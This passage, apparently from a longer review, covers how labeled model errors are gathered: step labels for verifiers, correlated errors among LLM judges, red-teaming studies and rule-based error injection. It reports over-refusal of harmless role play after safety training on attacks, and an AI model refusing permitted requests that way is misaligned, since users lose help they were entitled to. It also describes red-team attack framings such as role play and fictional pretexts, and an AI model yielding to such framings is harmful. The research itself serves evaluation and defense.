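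Requiring more than one success would catch more errors but also mark more valid steps as wrong. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues raised the threshold, the detectors they trained got worse.

They also compared three sources of step labels by training a detector on each and testing it on ProcessBench, the collection in which experts had marked the earliest wrong step. The F1 score here, from 0 to 100, combines the share of faulty solutions in which a detector finds that step with the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error.

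| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, all sets | F1, easiest set | Wrong step found, hardest set | Sound solutions passed, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Continuations gave the best labels for grade-school problems and the worst for hard ones. On the hardest set, the detector trained on their labels rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, which would be expected if many valid steps in its training data were labeled "wrong". Continuations and the judge can be compared more directly because they labeled the same solutions. The people labeled a different collection, and differences in its problems and solutions may explain part of their lead.

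The ranking changed when the detectors had to choose the best of eight solutions. The detector trained on continuations picked one with the right final answer 65.9% of the time, against 64.9% for the detector trained on human labels. Continuations predict final answers, and this test checks only those, so a developer who used this test alone would choose the detector that is worse at locating errors.

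The team then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a detector trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released detector of the same size, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. Automatic labels can therefore produce a better detector than human labels, given enough data and filtering. But the filter, like the experts' agreement rule in ProcessBench, may discard many of the subtler errors.

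These results come from 2024 models. A stronger model would solve more of the hard problems and so mark fewer valid steps as wrong. It would also recover from more mistakes, and the rule that one success is enough would mark those mistakes as correct.

### Errors that the judge shares

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it would have given the same wrong answer, it is likely to mark that answer right.

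Suppose a model gets 300 four-option multiple-choice questions wrong, and the judge would also get 200 of them wrong. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If both picked at random among the three wrong options on those 200 questions, they would agree on about 67, and the judge would catch 78% of the model's errors. If they agreed on 60% of the 200, the judge would accept 120 wrong answers and its recall would fall to 60%.

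Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models weaker than the grader and too low for stronger ones.

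Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions, including those that one or both models get right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right option plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for the wrong ones, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than expected by chance.

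Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Among 130 models, they also found that similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

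Question difficulty could also explain these patterns, since unrelated models may all fail on a hard question or choose the same tempting wrong option. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data using an estimated difficulty for each answer option. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

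Their second experiment complicates that finding. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the analysis treated whatever they all got wrong as difficult. The excess agreement returned as the researchers added other companies' models. If all the models in a dataset share a blind spot, the method will count it as difficulty. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which explanation holds for the leaderboard.

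A judge misses a shared error under either explanation, but the cause matters when a developer looks for a better judge. If models share the error because the question is hard, a stronger model may answer it correctly. If many models learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the developer may need a source of truth other than a model.

Newer models still tend to fail on the same questions. Chen tested 67 of them from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% implied by the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key rather than model errors. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for models from different families. The gap was only 0.02 on harder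 questions, so choosing a judge from another company helps a little at most.

Adding judges doesn't help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

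*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth, and a third of the questions came from those that divided people most, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

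The 2026 results are good evidence that the overlap persists, but less direct evidence about whether it grows with capability. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a partial retest, in which judges' errors stayed correlated when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier of model. This is a weaker result than an increase in correlation would be, and the difficulty problem that Jo and colleagues raise applies to the original trend as well.

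### The same wrong answer every time

Many checks use a single model, sampling several answers to the same question and treating variation among them as a warning sign. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that pass such a check. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning.

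In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow.

A detector that measured variation scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gets 0.5. The detector can do worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because they hardly vary, while some right answers vary more.

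Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They reworded each question, reordered its options or changed it in other ways, then measured how consistent the answers were. Their counts show both the value of the check and its cost:

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (score of 0.8 or more) | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
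| Less consistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

A third of the less consistent answers are wrong, which makes them a good source of labeled errors, but a developer who checked only those answers would miss 60% of the errors. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so asking again would not have exposed them. The counts come from many variants of at most 800 questions, so they are less certain than their size suggests.

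A different model may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They combined a detector trained on the first model's internal activity with one trained on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answers. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

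Zhang, Gondara and Novikova are less hopeful about using other models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The two findings are compatible, because an overlap can be small and still far exceed chance. The comparison with chance doesn't account for difficult questions, and most of the finance questions were multiple-choice, which limits the number of possible wrong answers.

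Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small set of examples against trusted labels before relying on agreement, as do Hossain and colleagues. For this check, the set has to include answers on which the model was consistent. At the error rate in the table, a random sample of 500 consistent answers would contain about 29 errors that the consistency check had missed.

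## Red teaming: errors provoked on purpose

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail. People or other models write inputs meant to draw out a harmful or wrong output, and a person or classifier judges whether each attempt succeeded. The practice started in military war games, where a red team played the enemy, and later spread to computer security, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

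A red team collects provoked errors, which the model really makes, rather than constructed ones. When an expert plants an error and a critic model overlooks it, the planted error is constructed and the critic's oversight is provoked. Builders of ordinary tests also choose their questions, but they usually want ones typical of a task, while a red team wants ones the model will get wrong.

This makes red teaming the best source of rare, severe errors. Suppose a model gives usable help with a serious crime once in every million ordinary replies. A random audit of 10,000 replies has about a 1% chance of including one case. If a red team finds a way of asking that works 5% of the time, it gets a case about every 20 attempts and can collect hundreds before the model's release. But all of those cases may come from that one way of asking.

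### Paying people to attack

Anthropic built one of the first large collections of red-team attacks, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company asked 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, producing a preference pair. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

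Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whatever the conversations contained. They could earn more by working faster, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, beginning with a particular letter. They could then produce many attacks with little thought by changing the group and the letter. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found that this did not change their comparisons between models, but it does limit the variety of the collection.

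Reviewers then labeled 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and nonviolent unethical behavior such as lying. Terrorism, self-harm, and child abuse were less common. The researchers saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python programs. Anthropic staff who tested informally found a kind of role-play attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

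The labels were also uncertain. Four people who judged whether attacks had succeeded agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Some workers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a useless one.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind gave attackers more specific assignments. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining randomly chosen settings: which safety rule to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The attackers chose only the topic. Google paid the 225 attackers for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Their 8,360 conversations averaged about 16 turns, while most of Anthropic's had four or fewer.

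The attacks covered the assigned groups fairly evenly, except for three groups from which Google could not recruit enough people. Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if attackers and annotators belonged to the targeted group. Annotators from that group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for annotators from outside it. For stereotypes, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Attackers from the targeted group were no more successful than other attackers.

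### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

A developer can also train a model to write attacks. For each harmful request on a list, the attacker model writes several attacks, the target model (the "defender") answers them, and a classifier decides which ones succeeded. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the successful attacks. In some systems, developers also train the defender to refuse the attacks that worked.

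Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, built such a system at Microsoft and found that the attacks grew more alike as training went on. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not fix the problem. Their training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attack with others on the same request. In its simplest form it gives each attack the weight

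weight = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The formula contains no term for novelty, so a copy of an earlier success earns as much as a new idea.

A small difference in success rate can then quickly become a large difference in use. Suppose an attacker uses two approaches equally often, one of which works 30% of the time and the other 20%. If each round of training multiplies an approach's share by its success rate and rescales the results, the better approach will make up 98% of attacks after ten rounds. This is the selection identity from earlier, applied ten times. Real training updates are less regular, but they also shift attacks toward the approach that works more often.

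*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the effect in three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. In each attack round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. Over a full run, the attacker trained 24 times and the defender 12.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what a text means, so that similar texts have embeddings close together. The measure compares the spread of these attacks with their spread before training:

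diversity retained = Σ d(b, now) / Σ d(b, before training)

Here d(b) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on request b. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as at the start, and Tava set 0.75 as the threshold for a real loss of variety. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker's first attempt at a request almost never succeeded at the start, but by the end it succeeded 85%, 58% and 77% of the time. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

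Part of the measured decline in diversity arose because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity retained was 0.68 to 0.72, with margins of error extending above 0.75. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which can make such figures look firmer than they are. Diversity declined in all three runs, which is more convincing than the exact numbers.

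One possible cause is that the defender learns to block most attacks, leaving only a few that work. Tava tested this in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), running each setup once. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against an untrained defender.

| Setup | Diversity retained, 12 attacker updates | Diversity retained, 24 updates | Success, 24 updates |
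|---|---|---|---|
| Defender trains too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender trains, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacks became less varied even when the defender never changed, so an adapting defender can't be the main cause. They lost variety sooner in that run, but this may be chance, because the first two setups were identical until the defender's first update and their results had already diverged by then. When the attacker learned more slowly, its attacks stayed more varied, partly because it had also learned less about how to succeed.

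The narrowing seems to start with the successful attacks. In the three earlier runs, they were more alike than the full set of attacks after every one of the 72 attacker updates, including the first. A new attack that resembled a previous success was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure. By the end of the run in which both models trained, more than 80% of attacks opened with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had largely stopped using approaches that still worked about half the time because another worked slightly better, although a developer collecting labeled errors would have wanted examples from both.

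Several methods reward variety directly. Earlier ones, which Tava lists, give credit for novelty, search for successful attacks of many types, or reward attacks that differ from past attempts. The newer *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards both new strategies and new content. When attacking leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest competing method. But it recognizes only strategies on a fixed list, which it can't extend during training.

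Rewarding variety can also interfere with learning to attack. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of goals used in training but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With another combination of models and settings, the same term made training collapse, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The researchers could not explain why.

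### Training on provoked errors

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding questions that a model fails on, with their right answers, to the training data improves the model. In a randomized experiment, crowdworkers read Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. One group tried to fool a model called BERT and another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, with a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong. A third group wrote questions without seeing a model.

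The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each method. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third model, gained 6 to 10 percentage points on three of them. On 12 other question sets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. It gave BERT significantly higher scores on nine of them, by more than 10 points on six. One exception was DROP, whose creators had also written questions to fool a model.

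The bonus changed what people asked about. In one comparison, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers stopped asking about them, which left few questions about dates in the training data. Models trained on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions, including those that had failed to fool the model, typically beat models trained only on the group's successes, both on the adversarial tests and on the 12 other sets.

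Wallace, Williams and colleagues replied in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) that one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds on a different task, which was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third saw no model. The test set was about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without trying to fool a model.

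Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but buying fewer of them was still a better use of the money. A different model, ALBERT, made only about 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data, so part of the benefit may depend on attacking the same model one intends to improve.

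Wallace and colleagues' statements all concerned the same ten paragraphs, in both training and testing. On two outside test sets, none of the three methods improved on the starting model. The two studies are therefore compatible. Many rounds of attack can cover a narrow area thoroughly, but neither study shows that the benefit extends to other material.

In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, updating the target model also made the data more varied, while the attacks in Tava became less varied even when the defender was trained. A likely reason is that retraining worked better against Wallace's crowdworkers. They fooled the updated model less often over time, so they had to think of new attacks. Tava's defender trained only briefly at each update, and the attacker's success rate kept rising, so its old attacks still worked.

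For language models that answer users' requests, the main drawback of training on attacks appears to be excessive refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama-3-8B answer each of 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, and trained the model on its own safe answers to the half that had most often drawn harmful ones. In some versions they also added harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as innocent role play, paired with helpful answers.

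| Training data | Harmful answers to attacks | Refusals, harmless prompts that look like attacks | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

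Training on attacks alone cut harmful answers by four-fifths, but the model then refused nearly a third of plain harmless prompts. Training on ordinary prompts had almost no such effect, so the attacks were responsible. Every role-play prompt in the attack data called for a refusal, and the model learned to refuse role play. Adding the look-alikes prevented some of these unnecessary refusals. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same pattern.

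*CHASE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with a trained attacker. Training on its attacks gave the defender broader protection than training on fixed templates did, but the defender also refused harmless fiction and role play, which attacks often use as disguises. Protection also does not always carry over to other tests. *AutoRed* (2025) trained Llama3-8B on 2,000 generated attacks. The model improved greatly on attacks in the same style, and attacks from one outside collection succeeded 25.2% less, but results on another hardly changed. The Llama models in these experiments are small and date from 2024, and stronger models may more easily tell an attack from an innocent request that resembles one.

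### Errors that nobody thinks to provoke

Red teams don't look for most of the mistakes that bother users. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from their own project, Anthropic's collection and a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and added conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They sorted all of them into 20 groups by similarity. The shares below come from their counts.

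| Topic group | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Account passwords and security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |

Two groups make up almost 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 2% of each red-team collection. The red teams also differ greatly. STAR's emphasis on bias comes from its instructions, so a developer can choose where the gaps will be by assigning attackers to topics, but this does not remove the gaps.

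The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat. STAR's attackers could not upload files, which ruled out some ordinary uses. User flags are selective too, since a person who got the help they wanted with a malicious act would have little reason to report the response.

Choices made for one collection often carry over to the next. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that some start from scratch while others adapt existing sets or draw on human conversations. AdvBench, a 2023 list of harmful requests, supplied training goals for Tava and for Bullwinkel and colleagues. An attacker trained on such a list may find many ways of asking for the same things, but its training does not reward finding harms that the list omits.

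Institutions in wealthy countries build most of these datasets, and most of the prompts are in English. The interviews also suggest that practitioners tend to overlook who is using the model and in what setting. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect this oversight to the idea of a hostile user, which red teaming inherited from computer security and which excludes harms that involve no attack. They cite a study in which language models gave speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A person could trigger that error by writing normally, and an attacker unfamiliar with the dialect might never think to test for it.

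Red teaming also doesn't measure how often an error occurs in use. Its success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. At the end of training, the first attempts of Tava's attackers worked on 58% to 81% of requests, but for every request, at least one of eight attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a prompt that produces a failure once in 64 tries, as some of Gupta and colleagues' did, has a 79% chance of producing at least one failure in 100 tries.

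The rate in ordinary use also depends on what users send:

error rate in use = Σ (share of requests that are x) × (chance that the model fails on x)

A red team can estimate how often a model fails on the prompts the team tries, but it learns nothing about how often users send those prompts. That may help explain why OpenAI's difficult prompts forecast changes in real use so poorly. Suppose one prompt makes a model fail half the time but accounts for one in a million requests, while another makes it fail once in a thousand times but accounts for 1% of requests. The second prompt causes 20 times as many errors, but a red team would probably keep the first and give up on the second after a few dozen attempts without a failure.

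## Errors made by editing correct answers with fixed rules

A developer can also produce labeled errors without waiting for a model to fail. In rule-based perturbation, a script creates a constructed error by changing one part of a correct text, program or proof according to a fixed rule, and records the change as the label. The method is older than language models. Software testers use it in mutation testing, where a tool puts small faults into working code to create altered programs, called mutants, and the testers check whether their tests catch the faults.

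This function returns the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A rule that replaces one comparison with another might turn `>` into `<` in the fourth line, so that the function returns the smallest number instead of the largest. The label gives the line, the kind of mistake and the correct version.

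Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, use a rule that imitates carrying mistakes in arithmetic. Their program finds a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carried digit, and swaps one sum for the other. For example, multiplying 1234 by 5678 includes the step 9872 + 86380 = 96252. In the leftmost column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, and changing that 9 to 10 gives 106252.

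Similar rules exist for prose. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) created training data for a detector of errors in Sinhala-to-English translations by swapping names, altering numbers, replacing words with their opposites, and exchanging the subject and object of a verb.

Editing correct answers with fixed rules gives the exact location of each error, and making more examples takes almost no extra work. Real errors can be very scarce. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, looked for Java bugs that caused certain kinds of crash and that programmers had fixed within a single method. They found only 170 usable examples among the 3,202 bugs in four public collections. By contrast, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, injected about 150,000 bugs of each of three types into Python code.

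### Edits that leave the answer correct

Suppose the rule changes `>` to `>=` in the function above. The edited function differs only when `x` equals `best`, where it replaces `best` with an equal number. It still returns the largest number, so the label "wrong" is false.

Software testers call such a program an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent. No general procedure can find them all, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable.

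The rate of equivalent mutants depends on the tool and the code. Reviewers for *LLMorpheus* (2024) examined 430 mutants that a rule-based tool had made and existing tests had failed to catch. They judged only 5 equivalent and could not decide about 30. The share among all the tool's mutants was probably lower, since tests catch many other mutants but never equivalent ones. Reviewers can be wrong, though, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) found that many developers struggle to recognize equivalent mutants.

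A common safeguard is to run tests and keep only the edits that make one fail. This also discards real errors that the tests miss, and those may be the subtlest. A failed test doesn't prove there is an error, either. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 120 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty, and Mahmud confirmed each label by simulation. Six of the "faulty" designs turned out to be equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. When AI models reviewed all the designs, those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss. The six came from AI-written code, but Mahmud used the same simulation check on a separate set of bugs made with fixed rules.

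Running tests can't show whether an edit to prose introduced an error. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke treat every sentence edited only by their rules as wrong by construction. Swapping the subject and object changes the meaning of "The manager contacted the client", but the same swap leaves "The manager met the client" true.

### How far real errors are from one edit

The main doubt about the method is whether real errors resemble these edits. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce studied changes to more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. Typical faults involved three to four tokens (names, numbers or symbols) and seldom matched any standard mutation rule. The researchers identified bug fixes with a classifier that was about 79% accurate.

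In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) took bug fixes that people had validated and searched for chains of edits that would turn each repaired file back into the buggy one. The 11 default rules of a popular tool fully recreated the bug in only 14 of 471 files. Adding five more flexible rules raised the number to 27.

Stein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most buggy programs are almost correct. They estimate that 40% of the bugs would be within four edits of a correct program if the right rules existed. Their rules could delete a call to another method but not add one, and could not add or remove a whole block, such as a check for missing data. General rules for such changes are difficult to write because a program has many places to insert a call and many possible calls to insert.

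Errors that no rule can produce never appear in the data, however many examples the program makes. For example, if a model misreads a question and then reasons correctly from its misreading, changing one number in a correct solution will not reproduce the error. *FormalRx* (2026) raises a similar objection for formal mathematics, where rule-based edits can miss subtle distinctions that depend on the mathematical context.

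### Bug detectors that failed on real code

By 2022, neural bug detectors trained on injected bugs exceeded 90% accuracy on test sets built the same way. When developers ran them on real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct.

He and colleagues trained a detector for misused variables, bugs in which the programmer has written the name of the wrong variable, and changed its test set in stages to find out why it did worse under realistic conditions. The detector was almost perfect on a test set that was half injected bugs and half correct code. Replacing the injected bugs with real ones cut precision by 7% and recall by 56%. Adding a large amount of correct code, to imitate how rare bugs are in practice, brought precision down to 3%. The low precision therefore came mostly from the rarity of bugs, and the lost recall came from differences between real and injected bugs.

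He et al. found their real bugs by searching project histories for changes that matched the injection rules, so each real bug, like each injected one, was a small edit away from correct code. Edit size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between them. He et al. injected bugs at random, while programmers probably confuse particular variables in particular places.

The remedy was to train the detector in two phases. It learned first from injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then from a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands or more correct functions. The table gives results on real bugs at a realistic base rate.

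| Training | Misused variables, precision | Misused variables, recall | Wrong operators, precision | Wrong operators, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic rate | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

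When trained only on real bugs, the detector for misused variables flagged nothing because it had too few examples. Mixing real and injected bugs worked poorly because the injected bugs far outnumbered the real ones. The fourth row separates the effect of the base rate from that of real bugs. Training on data where injected bugs were rare made the detector flag less code, which raised precision but greatly reduced recall. Using real bugs in the second phase improved both.

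Even with this remedy, the best detector missed 86% of the misused variables. In other repositories, He and colleagues checked 100 of their detectors' warnings of each type by hand. Of the warnings about misused variables, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems with code quality and 40 were false alarms. Of the warnings about function arguments in the wrong order, 80 were false alarms.

### Real and injected bugs in the same designs

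Those detectors are much weaker than today's language models. Mahmud tested 12 language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, as reviewers of hardware designs. Each model read a specification and one design, then judged whether the design was correct. The models could not run simulations.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, which a language model had made when writing the design, and an injected one. The injected bugs were single edits, such as a swapped operator, a flipped comparison or a number off by one. Twelve models judged each design with each kind of bug, for 504 judgments per kind. They missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 injected ones (1.8%). A developer who tested the models only on injected bugs would have underestimated their miss rate on real bugs by a factor of three.

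Mahmud suggests that an injected bug changes one visible token, whereas a language model's bug is embedded in code generated to look right. The experiment did not test this explanation. The counts are also small, and the judgments are not independent because every model reviewed the same 42 designs. One weak model can strongly affect such totals. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the 59 missed bugs in the full set of 114 designs. But 10 of the 12 models showed a difference in the same direction, so Llama can't explain all of it.

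Injected bugs also added no information about the reviewers' most common mistake, rejecting correct designs, which they did 325 times in the full set. On the 42 shared designs, reviewers made this mistake at about the same rate in both comparisons (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct designs were the same.

### Recognizing injected errors but not the model's own

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the rules by matching their edits to the mistakes that models make. They wanted to teach small models to notice and correct their own errors without the expense of reinforcement learning.

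They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For multiplication, they studied errors by two fine-tuned models and wrote six rules. One was the carrying rule above. The other five added a small random number, added a larger one, changed one digit at random, changed one digit to a nearby value, or replaced two neighboring digits. For Sudoku, they inserted illegal moves and moves that the puzzle did not yet force.

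In the training data, 80% of the solutions had no errors, and the rest had one to four errors injected at random steps. Each wrong step was followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. Training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

The researchers then checked how well the multiplication rules covered real errors. For each model family, they took 100 solutions containing a mistake, all generated by a model fine-tuned only on correct solutions. They cut each solution just before its first mistake and applied their rules to the next step 10,000 times. At least one attempt reproduced the exact mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

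To test whether the trained model recognizes mistakes, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first mistake and had the model continue. Some solutions contained injected errors. Others contained errors from a second model, which had the same starting point but had trained only on correct solutions. Wu and colleagues treat the second model's errors as the first model's own.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognized | Own errors recognized |
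|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognizing an error did not guarantee fixing it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of its own. In a quarter of the failures, it repeated the original mistake.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct injected errors but not errors that depend on context. They also considered whether checking a multiplication step might be as hard as doing it, but that can't explain the Sudoku result, because checking a Sudoku move against the rules is much easier than finding the next move.

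To see how context could matter when the rules reproduce nearly every mistake, let c be a particular step in a particular problem and e a particular wrong result. Then

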